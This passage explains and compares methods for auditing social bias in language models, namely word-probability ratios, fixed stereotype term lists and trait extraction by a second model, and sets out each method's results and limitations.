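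The associations also affected decisions. When the researchers asked models to sentence a murderer based on one unrelated tweet, they chose death for 27.7% of the dialect tweets and 22.8% of the standard ones. The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these figures don't describe current models.

Word probabilities, like word counts, need to be compared between groups. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) examined StereoSet, a test that gives a model a sentence with a gap and checks whether it assigns a stereotyped word a higher probability than an alternative. On the gender questions, the model RoBERTa gave the stereotyped word the higher probability 71% of the time. When the gender in each sentence was swapped, it still gave the same word the higher probability 64% of the time. One reason is that the stereotyped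 words tended to be more common in English. Taking the ratio of a word's probabilities for the two groups largely removes this effect.

In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) applied such a ratio to 16 open models. They compared the probability of each of 110 illnesses after "The person who is nonbinary has" with its probability after "The person who is a man has", and did the same for other identities. For "nonbinary", "transgender" and similar terms, the ratios were consistently higher for mental illnesses than for physical ones.

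As with "beard", part of this may reflect real differences in diagnosis, which the study did not examine. The test also used only one sentence pattern, so other wordings might give a different result. Some models may also have learned little about some of the terms. For example, Mixtral gave "genderqueer" and "two-spirit" a lower probability after "The person who has testosterone is" than a typical unrelated noun such as "windscreen".

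For auditors, the main advantage of this approach is that it gives the probability of a word such as "ignorant" without sampling error, even if the model would almost never write that word in a story. But the researcher has to choose the words and the sentence, so the method can't discover unexpected associations. The ratio can also be high when both probabilities are tiny, so users may never see the word. The probabilities aren't always available either. Hofmann and colleagues could not get them for all their adjectives from GPT-4, and Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024) note in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* that researchers can't inspect the internals of most large models, especially closed ones.

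### Counting a fixed list of terms

One practical advantage of a fixed list is that an auditor can apply it to any text, including text written by people. Cheng and colleagues took lists of stereotypes about Black and White Americans from an earlier psychological study and calculated what percentage of the words in each persona were on them. The models' personas contained a higher percentage of listed words than descriptions that people had written in response to the same prompt.

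That result is useful because a ratio between two of a model's own texts can't show whether the model stereotypes more than people do. But the people used a wider range of the listed words, while the models used only favourable ones such as "tall". A model that writes more about physical appearance would score higher for that reason alone. A fixed list also misses any word that isn't on it, as happened with "resilient".

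An auditor can combine the two methods by using ratios to find candidate words, removing those that stand out only because of their meaning or the plot, and counting the rest in new stories. These stories can come from other prompts or a newer model. The auditor then has to test only a few dozen words instead of thousands.

### Extracting traits instead of words

*Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* keeps the open search but analyzes statements about characters instead of words. Small open models wrote stories of up to ten sentences set in 87 places, such as schools. A second model, Qwen3-32B, listed each character's defining traits and split compound traits into simple ones. A program then merged traits with similar meanings. After the statistical tests, Qwen3-32B removed traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women.

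This deals with several of the problems above. Each trait belongs to a particular character, so an elder's insult need not count as a description of Elara. Similarly, "not weak" need not count as "weak". A trait can also capture an idea that no single word expresses, such as "struggles to communicate", which became more common for Asian characters when the prompt asked for a negative story.

The researchers checked the extraction by hand on 50 stories. About 93% of the extracted traits were correct, and the model found about 99% of the traits it should have. This only confirms that the traits are in the stories. People still have to judge whether "entrepreneur", which the framework linked to Black characters, is a harmful stereotype.

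The framework reports hundreds of associations for most groups, partly because its standard is low. A trait's score for a group is

(stories about the group with the trait − stories with the trait for the group where it is rarest) / all stories about the group

A trait counts as an association for a group if its score is above zero and the chi-squared test is significant. Suppose each of four groups has 100 stories, and a trait appears in 30, 29, 28 and 5 of them. The test is highly significant, so the trait counts as an association for the first three groups, even though the main difference is that it is rare in the fourth group's stories. This rule avoids hiding associations that several groups share, but it makes the number of associations a poor measure of bias.

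The results also depended on the prompt. In stories with law and policy settings, one of the strongest associations for women was "determined" when the story had one character and "nervous" when it had two. When the two-character prompt asked for difficulties or conflict, the number of associations for women rose from 277 to 524, while the number for Asian characters hardly changed, from 684 to 674.

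The biggest drawback of using a second model to extract traits is that it may have stereotypes of its own. It could describe the same behaviour as "supportive" in a man and "emotional" in a woman, and the difference would look like bias in the stories. An auditor can test for this by swapping the characters' genders in a sample of stories and extracting the traits again. Word counts don't have this problem, because anyone who counts the same text in the same way gets the same ratios.
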